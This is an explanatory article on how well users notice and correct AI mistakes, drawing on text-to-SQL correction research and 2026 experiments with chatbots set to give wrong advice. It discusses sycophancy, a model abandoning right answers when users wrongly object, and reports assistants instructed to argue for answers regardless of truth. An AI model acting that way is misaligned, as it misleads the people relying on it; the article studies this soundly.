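# Correcting AI errors in plain language: whether users can spot and fix a model's mistakes

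## What it means to correct a model in plain language

Language models, and the chatbots, database tools and software agents built on them, sometimes give wrong answers. Often only the person who asked is in a position to notice. That person can press a thumbs-down button, fix the work by hand, or write a free-form correction, which is a statement in the user's own words of what is wrong with an output or how to fix it. Writing one takes no special training, but it helps only if the user has noticed a real error and the model uses the correction properly. Researchers first studied both conditions closely in systems that answer questions from databases.

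Elgohary, Hosseini and Awadallah (2020), in *Speak to your Parser*, give a small case from SPLASH, their dataset of such corrections. Someone asks a theme-park database for all the locations whose names contain the word "film". A text-to-SQL system translates the question into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, and produces this parse (the formal query that serves as its reading of the question):

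```
SELECT Address FROM LOCATIONS WHERE Location_Name LIKE '%film%'
```

The filter is right, so the query finds the right rows, but it returns their addresses. The written correction is "Address is wrong. I want the name of the locations." The repair replaces the column name `Address` with `Location_Name`.

Even a repair this small takes several steps. The system has to *show* the user something they can judge, such as the SQL, an explanation of it in English, or the results. The user has to *notice* that something is wrong and *say* what it is in enough detail for the system to act on. The system then has to *apply* the correction to the query without breaking the parts that were right. Someone may also want to *keep* the correction, so that the next question about locations called "museum" does not return addresses again.

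What users see limits which errors they can notice. The error is obvious when a list shows street addresses instead of names. But if the query had returned names after searching for "film" in the wrong column, the list might have looked sensible, and the user would have needed an explanation of the query to find the mistake. Elgohary and colleagues therefore put an explanation first among the three things such a system needs. The other two are a way for people to give feedback and a way to use that feedback together with the original question. Their list leaves out noticing the error, which falls to the person, and keeping the correction, because they wanted to fix the query at hand, not retrain the parser.

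### Five ways to respond to a wrong output

A user who sees the addresses could respond in other ways than by writing a sentence. For the "film" query the possibilities look like this:

| Response | What the user does | What the system receives | What the user must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no verdict | Presses thumbs-down | The fact that the answer is wrong | Notice the error |
| Choice among options | Picks "location name" from a list of columns | The best of the options on offer | Compare the options |
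| Free-form correction | Writes that the address is wrong and the name is wanted | The place of the error and the remedy, in words | Notice the error and describe it |
| Direct edit | Replaces `Address` with `Location_Name` in the query | The exact change | Read and alter SQL |
| Label | Writes the whole correct query | A complete right answer | Do the task unaided |

A yes/no verdict, or binary feedback, carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when right and wrong answers are equally common. If one answer in ten is wrong, an accurate verdict carries about 0.47 bits on average. *Putting Humans in the Natural Language Processing Loop* (2021) notes that binary feedback is easy to collect but can over-simplify what the user means by ignoring the cases in between. In the "film" query, for example, a thumbs-down applies to the correct filter as well as the wrong column.

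Choosing among *k* options conveys up to log₂ *k* bits, so picking the right column out of the four in the locations table could convey two. But someone has to list the options first. Elgohary and colleagues describe a 2018 system by Izzeddin Gur and colleagues that asked users multiple-choice questions about a narrow, predefined set of parsing errors. Users of such a system have no option to select for an error outside the set. Developers of AI assistants have made heavy use of a different kind of choice, between two whole answers. This doesn't require a list of possible errors, but according to *Feedback Descent* (2025), the comparison discards the reason one answer is better, and with it any hint of how to improve.

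Edits and labels both give exact information, but they are different kinds of feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) defines a correction as a change Δξ to a stretch of the system's behaviour ξ, such that ξ + Δξ is better than ξ. It defines a demonstration as a sample of expert behaviour that does not depend on anything the system did. In database terms, the direct edit is a correction and the label is a demonstration. A correction only has to improve the output, so errors can remain after an edit, whereas a label is supposed to be entirely right. A label is also usually the larger piece of work. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes demonstrations as nearly always coarser than corrections, covering an entire episode rather than a few steps.

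Free-form correction falls between a verdict and a label in both information and effort. Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue this about training language models in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*. A verdict supplies a single bit per attempt, while full demonstrations are rich but costly to collect at scale. In text, a person can point to the error, name the constraint that the answer broke, or suggest a fix. However, *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) cites a finding that people take about three times as long to give feedback in language as to state a preference between two outputs.

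A sentence also needs interpretation, which a click on a well-designed option does not. The first half of the "film" correction locates the error but leaves three other columns as candidates. The second half, on its own, could mean that the user wants names next to the addresses. Together they make the intended change clear, but the system still has to work out that "the name of the locations" refers to the column `Location_Name`. A longer query and a vaguer sentence leave much more room for error.

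### What corrections gain and what they cost

Users sometimes object to answers that were right, and a model may give in to them. So corrections move answers in both directions, from wrong to right and from right to wrong. Six rates are enough for a first account of the balance:

- *e*, the error rate: the share of outputs that are wrong;
- *d*, the detection rate: the share of wrong outputs that users recognise as wrong;
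- *u*, the share of recognised errors for which the user writes a usable correction;
- *a*, the share of usable corrections that the model applies successfully;
- *f*, the false-alarm rate: the share of correct outputs that users take to be wrong, on the assumption that they then write a correction;
- *c*, the rate at which the model gives in to a mistaken correction, one form of what researchers call sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user even when the user is wrong.

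The net gain per output is the share of answers repaired minus the share spoiled:

**net gain = e·d·u·a − (1 − e)·f·c**

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, with *e* = 0.10, *d* = 0.5, *u* = 0.8, *a* = 0.9, *f* = 0.05 and *c* = 0.3. Ten answers are wrong. Users notice five of them and write usable corrections for four, and the model repairs 3.6. Users also wrongly object to 4.5 of the 90 right answers, and the model changes 1.35 of those to wrong answers. The net gain of 2.25 correct answers raises accuracy from 90% to 92.25%.

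Because the first term is a product, a weak early stage limits how many errors the later stages can repair. With *d* at 0.5, even perfect wording and perfect application could repair at most five of the ten errors. In the invented case, raising *a* from 0.9 to 1 would add 0.4 repaired answers per hundred, while raising *d* from 0.5 to 0.8 would add more than two. Lowering *c* from 0.3 to 0.1 would save 0.9 right answers, even if no one got better at spotting errors.

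Corrections that help with one model can do net harm with a more accurate one. Suppose the error rate falls to 0.02 and nothing else changes. Corrections now repair 0.72 answers per hundred and spoil 1.47, for a net loss of 0.75. The break-even point, where *e*/(1 − *e*) equals *f·c*/(*d·u·a*), is an error rate of 4%. Below that rate, corrections spoil more answers than they repair because there are so few errors to repair. The 4% figure comes from invented numbers and should not be taken as an estimate. But for any fixed values of the other five rates, corrections do net harm once the error rate is low enough, as long as users raise some false alarms and the model sometimes changes a right answer in response.

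The formula is crude because it counts a misspelt name and a wrong drug dose as one error each. It also treats the rates as independent, but a better model's remaining errors are probably harder to notice, so *d* may fall along with *e*. It covers only one round of correction and leaves out the user's time. It is still useful for interpreting experiments, since few measure all six rates. Correction accuracy, the share of wrong outputs that become right after the model receives feedback, corresponds to *u·a* when experimenters give people only wrong outputs and tell them the outputs are wrong. A high figure from such an experiment gives no information about *d*, *f* or *c*.

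### Repairing an answer and improving the model

The net gain covers only the answers that users correct. Developers usually also hope that the model will make fewer such errors in future, which is a separate aim with its own requirements.

Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, organise their survey of language feedback around how long its effects last. If someone tells a model that its third step is wrong and that it should have divided by 2 instead of 4, the message affects one attempt at a problem but doesn't change the model. The same message can have a lasting effect if developers later use it in training, which changes the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine its behaviour). Between these two, a system can store written lessons in a memory and retrieve them in later episodes. Tayal and colleagues warn that bad entries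 in such a memory carry mistakes into those episodes. A user's mistaken correction can therefore spoil many answers instead of one.

A model can get better at using corrections without making fewer errors on its first attempt. Song and colleagues used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on exchanges in which the model answers, receives a written critique and tries again. With the standard method, second attempts improved but first attempts hardly did, because the training rewarded good use of a critique and the model has no critique to use on its first attempt. Song and colleagues therefore had to design separate training objectives to carry the content of the critiques over into the first answer.

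The two aims can also require different sentences. *Social Learning through Interactions with Other Agents* (2024) gives the example of a pupil who writes 18 + 17 = 25. A teacher could mark the sum as incorrect, give the right answer, 35, or remark that the pupil forgot to carry the ten. Giving 35 corrects this sum but leaves the pupil to work out what went wrong. The remark about carrying takes more effort to use, but it applies to every sum that involves carrying. The "film" correction is closer to giving the right answer. It identifies the column this user wanted this time, but one correction cannot establish whether people who ask for "locations" generally want names.

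### From paraphrased queries to free-form feedback

The stages of a correction entered computing one at a time. *Developing A Natural Language Interface To Complex Data* (Hendrix, Sacerdoti and colleagues, 1978) describes LADDER, a system that let people query large databases of naval data in English. *Mechanical Intelligence* (Moore, Haas and colleagues, 1979) reports that groups of users without a computing background doubted LADDER's performance at every stage of a query. The developers responded by printing an English paraphrase of each database query, so that users could check the interpretation. If someone asked which ships with a doctor aboard were within 900 nautical miles of the British Bombardier, LADDER first printed "For SHIP equal to BRITISH BOMBARDIER, give the POSITION and DATE." Users could also teach it their own wordings. After the command `DEFINE CONNIE LIKE CONSTELLATION`,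 it would accept questions about "Connie". LADDER therefore had a way to show users its interpretation and a way to keep what they taught it, though the define commands were surprisingly hard to use, partly because the training workbook explained them wrongly.

For a long time, people who got no answer from a natural language interface to a database could do little except rephrase, often without knowing whether that would help. *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch, 1995) describes users who kept rewording questions about salaries for a system that had no salary information. Around 2010, researchers began to train parsers using only judgments of whether an output was right or wrong. Elgohary and colleagues trace this work from James Clarke and colleagues in 2010 to Srinivasan Iyer and colleagues in 2017. Iyer's team had people judge query results,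 added the approved queries to the training data, and had crowd workers supply correct queries for the rest. In 2018, Igor Labutov, Bishan Yang and Tom Mitchell studied free-form feedback on parses for email and biographical research. Two years later, Elgohary and colleagues applied this kind of feedback to SQL, using corrections from people who knew no SQL, across well over a hundred databases.

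## Database queries explained step by step: can people without SQL check them?

Elgohary and colleagues argued for free-form correction because most mistakes by text-to-SQL parsers were minor, so people could often detect them and suggest fixes. That claim needs evidence about detection as well as size, because a wrong query can differ from the right one by a single word and still look fine to someone reading an English account of it. For SPLASH, the team measured the errors and also recorded whether people who knew no SQL could tell wrong queries from right ones.

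### Turning queries into steps

To get realistic errors, the team collected them from a working parser. The questions came from Spider, a large set of English questions about 200 databases, each with a correct ("gold") SQL query. The team trained a parser called Seq2Struct on 80% of Spider's training questions and ran it on the remaining 20%, repeating this three times with different questions held out. This produced 3,183 queries that did not match the gold ones. The team added 1,192 more errors from the parser's lower-ranked outputs, using cases where the top two outputs had similar probabilities. Seq2Struct got 41.3% of Spider's development questions right, the best result anyone had reached by June 2019.

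The explanations came from templates. A program strips a query down to its skeleton by replacing the names, values and operators with blanks, looks up a hand-written English text for that skeleton, and fills the blanks in again. Elgohary and colleagues wrote texts for the 57 most common skeletons, which cover 85% of Spider's queries. The other 15% have no explanation, so wrong queries with an unusual structure fell outside the study. One of the paper's examples is this query about web browsers:

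```
SELECT id, name FROM browser GROUP BY id ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC
```

Step 1 of its explanation is "Find the number of rows of each value of id in browser table," which covers the grouping and counting. Step 2 finds the id and name "with largest value in the results of step 1". The English is stiff, but readers can follow it without knowing what `GROUP BY` means.

Ten crowd workers without SQL knowledge read these explanations. They saw the question, the steps, and the database's tables with column names and two sample rows each, but not the SQL. The researchers chose them for their record on other tasks and their command of English, and paid them by the hour so that they would not rush. An item took six minutes on average. After each batch of about 500 items, the researchers reviewed a sample of each worker's answers, dropped workers whose answers were inaccurate, and had all of their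 items redone.

In one item, the question asked for the names and salaries of instructors who advise students from the Math department. The explanation's only step was "find the name, salary of instructor table for which dept_name equals Math". Anyone who compares the two can see that the step selects instructors who work in Math and leaves out the students. Fixing the query would require more tables, but an annotator could find the error without knowing that.

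### How small the errors were

Elgohary and colleagues measured each error by the number of edits that separate the wrong query from the gold one. An edit replaces, inserts or deletes a stretch of neighbouring tokens (words or symbols). Over 78% of the wrong queries were within three edits of the gold. Of the edits, 68.1% involved a single token, and 89.2% of those changed the name of a table or column. So the typical error was a wrong or missing name, as in the "film" query. Many of the longer edits involved a join, which combines rows from two tables.

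*Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (Ning, Tian and colleagues, 2023) repeated this kind of measurement on four later systems, using 2,288 Spider questions. The best of the four was DIN-SQL, which guides GPT-4 through the task in stages.

| System | Accuracy | Wrong queries | Fixable by changing one word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAZP | 53.6% | 1,062 | 208 (19.6%) |
| BRIDGE | 62.7% | 853 | 34 (4.0%) |
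| SmBop | 81.2% | 431 | 46 (10.7%) |
| DIN-SQL with GPT-4 | 86.7% | 304 | 58 (19.1%) |

The 19.1% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 78%, so the difference doesn't show that errors had grown. Elgohary and colleagues counted a run of neighbouring changes as one edit, while Ning and colleagues counted each word separately. Adding a missing `JOIN student ON enrolment.student_id = student.id` is one edit by the first method and six by the second. The cut-offs also differ, since one figure covers up to three edits and the other only one. Ning and colleagues warn that their distances may be too large, because a query sometimes becomes correct before it matches the gold query word for word.

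Comparisons within each study are safer. The share of one-word errors does not rise or fall steadily with accuracy. It is almost the same for the least and most accurate of the four systems, and much lower for the other two. All four distributions have a long tail of queries that need many changes. The tail would probably be longer if Ning and colleagues had included Spider's "extra hard" questions, which even DIN-SQL got right less than half the time.

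In a second comparison, *NL-EDIT* (Elgohary, Meek and colleagues, 2021) measured errors in SPLASH and from three newer parsers the same way, by counting the pieces of each clause that someone would have to add or remove. The number of errors per query hardly changed as parser accuracy rose from 41.3% to 69.7%. But the better parsers failed mostly on complex questions, and the average explanation grew from 26.4 tokens to 34.0. The team suspected that their correction model did worse with the better parsers mainly because it had to locate the error in a longer explanation, which a person reading the explanation also has to do.

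### Errors made by newer systems

Findings from 2025 and 2026 are mixed on whether the remaining errors are still small. For *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025) spent about 840 person-hours sorting 4,602 queries that had failed the benchmarks' tests. They looked for a series of edits that would correct each query. For more than a third of the errors, they found none and judged that the query needed a complete rewrite.

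That share was higher with the stronger model. When the method MAC-SQL ran on GPT-3.5, complete rewrites made up 97 of the 188 errors on Spider (52%). On GPT-4o, they made up 83 of 108 (77%). On BIRD, a harder benchmark, the share rose from 35% to 44%. The number of rewrites fell on both benchmarks, but the number of smaller errors fell much faster, from 91 to 25 on Spider. This is consistent with better models eliminating the easy mistakes first, and it counts against the assumption that the remaining errors will be simple to fix. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the "rewrite" label depends on the researchers' judgment.

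By contrast, two studies describe local errors, which can be fixed while leaving most of the query as it is, though a missing condition can still run to many words. *UniQL* (2026), which tests models on several dialects of SQL, attributes most failures in most dialects to wrong filters, values, tables or columns inside queries whose overall structure is plausible. *Beyond the Harness* (2026) reports that, after models received better background material on company databases, some failures to find the right tables turned into wrong columns or conditions within the right tables.

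The queries can be far longer than Spider's. In *EntSQL*, Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from one company's real questions about finance, personnel and other business matters, with gold queries that average 389 tokens. They tested eight systems built on models from early 2026. The best, a coding agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered 15.9% of the questions correctly when it had the relevant business documents. They also sorted 982 failures of another model, Qwen 3.6 Max, and found that the main fault in 54.6% of them was a wrong filter, such as a missing condition or a condition on the wrong column.

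A reader may need to know the company's rules to see that a filter is wrong. If the fiscal year starts in April, a step that selects "year equals 2025" can look right but pick the wrong twelve months. SQL skill alone does not help much here. When Liao and colleagues asked experts to write 212 of the queries, the experts got 33.5% right using only the question and the database structure, and 84.0% right when they also had short excerpts of the relevant business rules. Users without SQL may even have an advantage. An accountant who knows when the fiscal year starts could catch a filter error that a database expert from outside the company would miss. SPLASH could not measure this advantage because its annotators did not know the databases.

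### What the annotators caught

The annotators worked on 5,409 items, of which 427 had a correct query. They recognised 96.4% of these correct queries and wrongly rejected about 15. In the other 4,982 items, the query did not match the gold query, but the annotators accepted 279 of them. When the researchers examined the accepted queries by hand, they agreed with the annotators 95.5% of the time. Two queries can look different and mean the same thing. For example, one might ask for a price between 10 and 20 and the other for a price of at least 10 and at most 20.

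Elgohary and colleagues do not give a detection rate, but it can be estimated from these numbers. If 4.5% of the 279 acceptances were mistaken, about 13 wrong queries were accepted. Subtracting the roughly 266 equivalent queries from the 4,982 leaves about 4,700 wrong ones. Missing 13 of those is a miss rate of about 0.3%, or a detection rate of about 99.7%.

This calculation assumes that every query the annotators rejected was wrong. The researchers describe checking the acceptances but not the rejections. If some of the 4,703 rejected queries were equivalent to the gold query, those rejections were false alarms. The figure of 13 is also approximate, because no whole number out of 279 rounds to 95.5%. The researchers may have examined only a sample.

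The calculation also counts every rejection as a recognised error, even if the annotator objected to the wrong thing. That was probably uncommon, since 81.5% of a sample of 200 corrections described a complete fix. Finally, the rates come from work that had passed quality control, whereas ordinary users have no one to redo their careless judgments.

### When most answers are right

A detection rate near 100% is less impressive when nearly everything is wrong, because someone who rejected every item without reading it would also catch all the errors. But the annotators rejected only about 15 of the 427 correct queries, so they must have been reading the explanations and telling good ones from bad. It is still uncertain how well they would have done without a strong reason to expect errors.

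The annotators had a reason to expect mistakes. According to the body of the paper, they first decide whether the query answers the question and write a correction only if it does not. But the instructions in the appendix introduce the steps with the words "it turned out that something is wrong with the steps", and only the seventh of twelve points mentions a box to tick if all the steps are correct. Someone who reads this will keep looking for a fault, which should raise both the detection rate and the number of false alarms. The 3.6% may therefore be too high for people who don't start out expecting a fault.

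Experience with the task would have taught the annotators the same thing, since about 92% of the queries did not match the gold and roughly 87% were really wrong. The mix may also have varied a great deal from batch to batch. Spider's development set has 1,034 questions, and Seq2Struct answered exactly 427 of them correctly. Adding those 1,034 to the 4,375 errors from the training questions gives 5,409, the total number of items. If that is where the correct queries came from, about four in ten development items were correct and hardly any of the others were. (The match isn't perfect evidence. By the paper's own count, the templates could explain only 511 of the 607 wrong development queries, so the total may include some items that nobody could have judged.)

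The correct queries were probably also easier to judge, because parsers tend to succeed on simple questions, and simple queries have short explanations. The 3.6% false-alarm rate may not hold for a correct answer to a complicated question, where a long, awkward explanation could make a careful reader suspicious.

Even if both rates stayed the same for a more accurate system, a larger share of the user's objections would be mistaken. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, an error rate of 5%. The user flags practically all of those 50, along with 3.6% of the 950 right answers, which is 34. So 34 of the user's 84 objections, about four in ten, are mistaken. The table shows the same calculation for other error rates, starting with the one in SPLASH.

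| Share of answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged, per 1,000 | Right answers flagged, per 1,000 | Share of flags that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 87% | 867 | 5 | 0.5% |
| 20% | 199 | 29 | 13% |
| 5% | 50 | 34 | 41% |
| 2% | 20 | 35 | 64% |

Only the error rate changes from row to row, as in the introduction's net-gain example. At the 5% error rate, 58% of the flags would be mistaken if the user caught only half the errors.

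Checking can be worthwhile even when four in ten flags are mistaken. The introduction's invented rates were 0.8 for usable corrections, 0.9 for successful repairs and 0.3 for giving in to mistaken objections. At those rates, the 5% case gives about 36 answers repaired and 10 spoiled per 1,000. But a system that treated every objection as proof of an error would spoil all 34 of the right answers the user flagged.

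At six minutes an item, checking 1,000 answers takes 100 hours, or about two hours for each of the 50 errors. Real users would need less time because they already know their own question and don't have to write a correction when the answer is right. They would still spend most of their checking time on correct answers.

### Small errors that are hard to see

Database software rarely helps users find a model's mistakes. *NL2SQL-BUGs* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examined 170 errors that a model called CodeS made on the Spider benchmark and found that 168 were errors of meaning. Such queries run without an error message but return the wrong answer.

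Some of these errors are a single word. Liu and colleagues found a gold query in BIRD that should return the top four teams by speed of attack but sorts in ascending order, so it returns teams from the bottom of the ranking. A SPLASH-style explanation would accurately state the sort direction and say that the query keeps the first four rows, but the reader would still have to work out that the first rows of an ascending list are the lowest. BIRD's own annotators, who write SQL, missed the error.

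Other small errors leave no trace in the explanation. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, describe a question about the weather near latitude 26.75 and longitude 51.5, a point in the Persian Gulf. The gold query passes the two numbers in that order, but the function expects the longitude first, so the query looks up a place in north-western Ukraine. An English explanation that repeated the numbers would match the question exactly. Only someone who knew how the function works, or who noticed that the July temperatures were oddly low for the Gulf, would suspect an error. The team found many other faults in the benchmarks. They judged 52.8% of the items in a widely used subset of BIRD to have annotation errors, which is also a reason to be careful with error statistics that treat BIRD's gold queries as correct.

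Capital letters can have the same effect. When asked about channels with high-definition TV, DIN-SQL with GPT-4 wrote a query that looks for the value "Yes", which Ning and colleagues classed as a capitalization error. A user who read "high_definition_TV equals Yes" would have good reason to approve it. The result might reveal the error, because a filter that matches nothing returns an empty table. Shen and colleagues note that wrong conditions often produce empty results, which makes an empty table a useful warning sign.

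SPLASH probably contains no queries whose only error is a wrong value. *NL-EDIT* notes that Spider's standard comparison ignores the values in a query's conditions, so it would have counted such queries as correct. Some of the 15 or so false alarms could have been annotators correctly objecting to a wrong value. Value errors appeared in 27% of the queries that DIN-SQL with GPT-4 got wrong, so the annotators' high detection rate doesn't cover a type of error that was common in a later system.

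An explanation can also be wrong about the query. Step 2 of the browser example describes finding the entry with the largest count, but the query has no limit and returns every browser, sorted. The templates were supposed to use "largest" only when a query keeps a single row, so either the explanation is wrong or the printed query is missing its limit. In the Math example, the query accepts any department whose name contains "math", but the step describes a name that "equals Math". A user who wants what the explanation describes might approve a query that does something else. A clumsy explanation can also lead a user to object to a correct query.

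People who see only the explanation cannot catch an error it hides, so they need something else to compare it with. *SQLucid* (2024) describes a later system for non-experts that keeps the step-by-step explanation, because people can reason about a few steps more easily than about a large table of results, and adds visual highlights that link the question to the parts of the query. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) reports that 30 participants completed 85% of their tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67% and 56% with two earlier tools. SQLucid also lets users edit the explanation directly, and the scores combine finding errors with fixing them, so they cannot show how much of the gain came from better checking.

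## Whether people notice errors that nobody has pointed out

SPLASH's annotators knew they were looking for faults. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually just wants the answer, and nothing on the screen marks wrong answers. Several research teams reproduced that situation in 2026 by giving people an assistant that was wrong some or all of the time, without telling them which answers to distrust.

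### Faulty advice on short reasoning problems

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) used questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each of which has a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents.

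In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions in a university laboratory. Of these people, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the tempting wrong answer on about half of the questions, chosen at random, and the right answer on the rest. It added a short rationale to every answer.

People opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. They followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore rejected about one wrong answer in five, which is a rough measure of how often they noticed errors. They also rejected 7.3% of the correct answers.

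People who worked alone got 45.8% of the questions right. People with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was set to be correct and 31.5% right when it was set to be wrong. These averages include questions on which people did not open the chat, but those can be separated out using the published rates. When people did not ask the chatbot, they were right about 45% of the time, the same as people who had no chatbot, so the questions they did ask about were probably no harder for them. After reading faulty advice, they were right only about 19% of the time, which means the advice led them to miss more than half of the questions they would have got right alone.

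Shaw and Nave ran two more experiments, one with a time limit (485 people) and one with a bonus and feedback (450 people). The table gives rejection rates for questions where people opened the chat.

| Condition | Wrong advice rejected | Right advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20.2% | 7.3% |
| Second, no time limit | 25.4% | 19.7% |
| Second, 30 seconds per question | 27.7% | 32.6% |
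| Third, no bonus or feedback | 20.0% | 12.4% |
| Third, bonus and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% |

Under the 30-second limit, people rejected right advice at least as often as wrong advice, so the 27.7% is no evidence that they could tell the two apart. Even at the first experiment's rejection rates, people using an assistant that was wrong one time in ten would reject about three right answers for every wrong answer they rejected.

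People's confidence was a poor indicator of whether the chatbot had made errors. In the first experiment, those with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, and their confidence did not fall reliably as the number of faulty answers rose. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence in each answer and were about equally sure after good and bad advice.

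These questions are unusually hard to check in one respect, because the chatbot's wrong answer was the one many people would have given anyway. Some of them therefore accepted an error they had already made themselves. Most chatbot errors don't match a mistake the user would have made.

### False facts, and people who knew better

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people across five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. They chose details that are largely missing from text on the internet, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of them wrong. Several stronger models often answered correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest question. Participants could always decline to answer.

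In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6%. In the second of the two original comparisons, which used recorded wrong answers instead of a live model, the figures were 44% and 3%. This matters for correction because people who have accepted an answer have no reason to look further, as they might if they still felt unsure.

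The last experiment comes closest to measuring whether people notice errors, because it showed them the wrong answer whether or not they wanted it. With no money at stake, they answered 7% of the questions correctly and declined to answer 1%, so they rejected at least 8% of the wrong answers. They may have rejected others and then guessed wrongly. People who saw no advice got 27% right, so seeing a wrong answer cut the share of correct answers by roughly three quarters.

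Most of these participants did not know the answer, so they had little to compare the advice with. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested psychology students who had their own answers to compare it with. The students first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then received advice on five of the questions. In the conversation condition, an assistant built on GPT-4.5 gave the advice, and the researchers had instructed it to argue for a particular answer, whether or not that answer was correct.

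In the third experiment, with 420 students, the final question for each student was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95%. The assistant argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had received no feedback on earlier questions, 38% gave up their right answer if the assistant had been correct four times before, and 48% did so if it had been wrong four times. This difference could easily be due to chance.

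Ordinary users might do better or worse than these students. They might do worse because the students had committed to an answer beforehand, so the assistant's disagreement warned them that somebody was wrong. A user who asks before forming an opinion gets no such warning. But ordinary users might also do better, because the assistant was trying to change the students' minds, and a chatbot that makes an unintentional mistake may not argue for it unless the user objects.

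Students who were less confident in their answers rarely resisted the assistant. Jones and colleagues' second experiment, with 128 students and no feedback, ended with a question on which the student felt unsure. When the assistant argued against the student's answer, students gave in 88% to 90% of the time, whether it had been right on all, half or none of the earlier questions. The assistant that was always wrong had already contradicted each student on two questions that the student had answered correctly and confidently. In a survey afterwards, students rated it as wrong somewhat more often than the assistant that was always right, but their suspicion did not change what they did on the final question.

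### What the user has to know

The rates so far run from about 8% to 62%, and SPLASH's annotators caught nearly everything. Differences in method account for some of that range, but the errors also require different knowledge. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for five vegetarian dinners for a guest with a nut allergy. The plan could go wrong in several ways:

| Error | Example in the dinner plan | What the user must know | Measured rate |
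|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch with what the user wanted | One dinner contains chicken | Their own request | Nearly all, in SPLASH, by people expecting faults |
| Contradiction | A recipe needs three tins of tomatoes and its shopping list has two | Only what is on the page | 20% for Shaw and Nave's reasoning errors; 42% with bonus and feedback |
| Visible failure | A link to a recipe does not open | Nothing, once they try it | None in these experiments |
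| False fact that sounds right | "Romesco sauce contains no nuts" | The fact, or where to look it up | At least 8% for obscure film details; 52–62% for people confident of the right answer |
| Omission | No advice to check jars of pesto for cashews | What a complete answer would include | None in these experiments |

The user is the best judge of a mismatch between what they wanted and what the model produced. Someone who minds chicken can object to it without any training, even though a professional cook could not have said whether they would mind. The user still has to read far enough to reach the mismatch and be able to recognize it. In a database query, they may need an explanation in English to do so, and even a good explanation will not help someone who has not decided what they want.

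People can also spot a contradiction without outside knowledge, if they pay attention. Marcoccia and colleagues' paper contains one. In the last experiment, money improved accuracy only when people saw the AI's advice, but a summary sentence a few lines later says it did so only when advice was *unavailable*. A reader can catch this by comparing the sentence with the numbers above it. Similarly, the bat-and-ball answer of ten cents contradicts the prices in the question. Everyone who accepted an answer like that could have refuted it using what was on the screen, so the 20% in the table is a sign that people often skip a check they are capable of making.

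Errors are easiest to notice when they cause a visible failure, at least for someone who tries to use the answer. When a program stops with an error message, the user knows something is wrong, although they may not know what. It is risky to treat a run without an error message as proof that the answer is correct. Liu and colleagues found that wrong database queries rarely produce one.

Noticing a false fact or an omission depends on knowledge of the subject, but a false fact at least gives the reader a claim to question. A cautious host could look up "Romesco sauce contains no nuts", but would have to think of cashews unprompted to notice the missing advice about pesto. None of these teams planted omissions, and a two-choice question cannot contain one.

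Expertise should help most with those last two kinds of error. None of these experiments compared experts with novices, so the best available substitute for expertise is how sure people were before they saw the advice. In Jones and colleagues' second experiment, the odds that students would adopt the assistant's answer fell by about 24% with each additional ten points of confidence. Confidence is a poor substitute, though, because confident people also keep wrong answers. On the opening questions of the first two experiments, students were very sure of their answers, and 43% of those who were right resisted false advice. Of those who were wrong, 16% resisted true advice, and in a real conversation they would be writing mistaken corrections.

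### How the answer sounds

A plausible explanation makes a wrong answer harder to reject. Jones and colleagues tested this by giving some students a conversation with an assistant whose answer was wrong, and others a single line that stated the wrong answer without reasons. Without feedback, 38% to 48% of students abandoned the right answer they felt surest of after a conversation, compared with 16% to 19% after the single line. The conversations in the first experiment lasted little more than a minute on average. People who ask a chatbot to explain its answer may therefore become less likely to notice a mistake, unless they can check the explanation step by step.

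An assistant's tone also affects how much people trust it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) recruited 477 people to try what they believed was a new health assistant. Each person sent one prompt from a prepared list and received false information, written in either a more or a less conversational style. Those who got the more conversational version trusted the assistant more. Liao and Sundar attribute this to a weakening of the usual belief that machines are mechanical and incapable of subjective judgment. Some of the false claims were far from subtle, such as one that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer, which McVerry (2026) mentions in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a university news article about the experiment.

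Liao and Sundar measured how credible people found the assistant, and their result is good evidence that style affects trust. They did not measure how many people recognised the claim as false, so their result cannot give a detection rate. Everyone in the experiment also received misinformation, so it cannot show whether a friendly tone makes people worse at telling true claims from false ones or just more willing to believe both.

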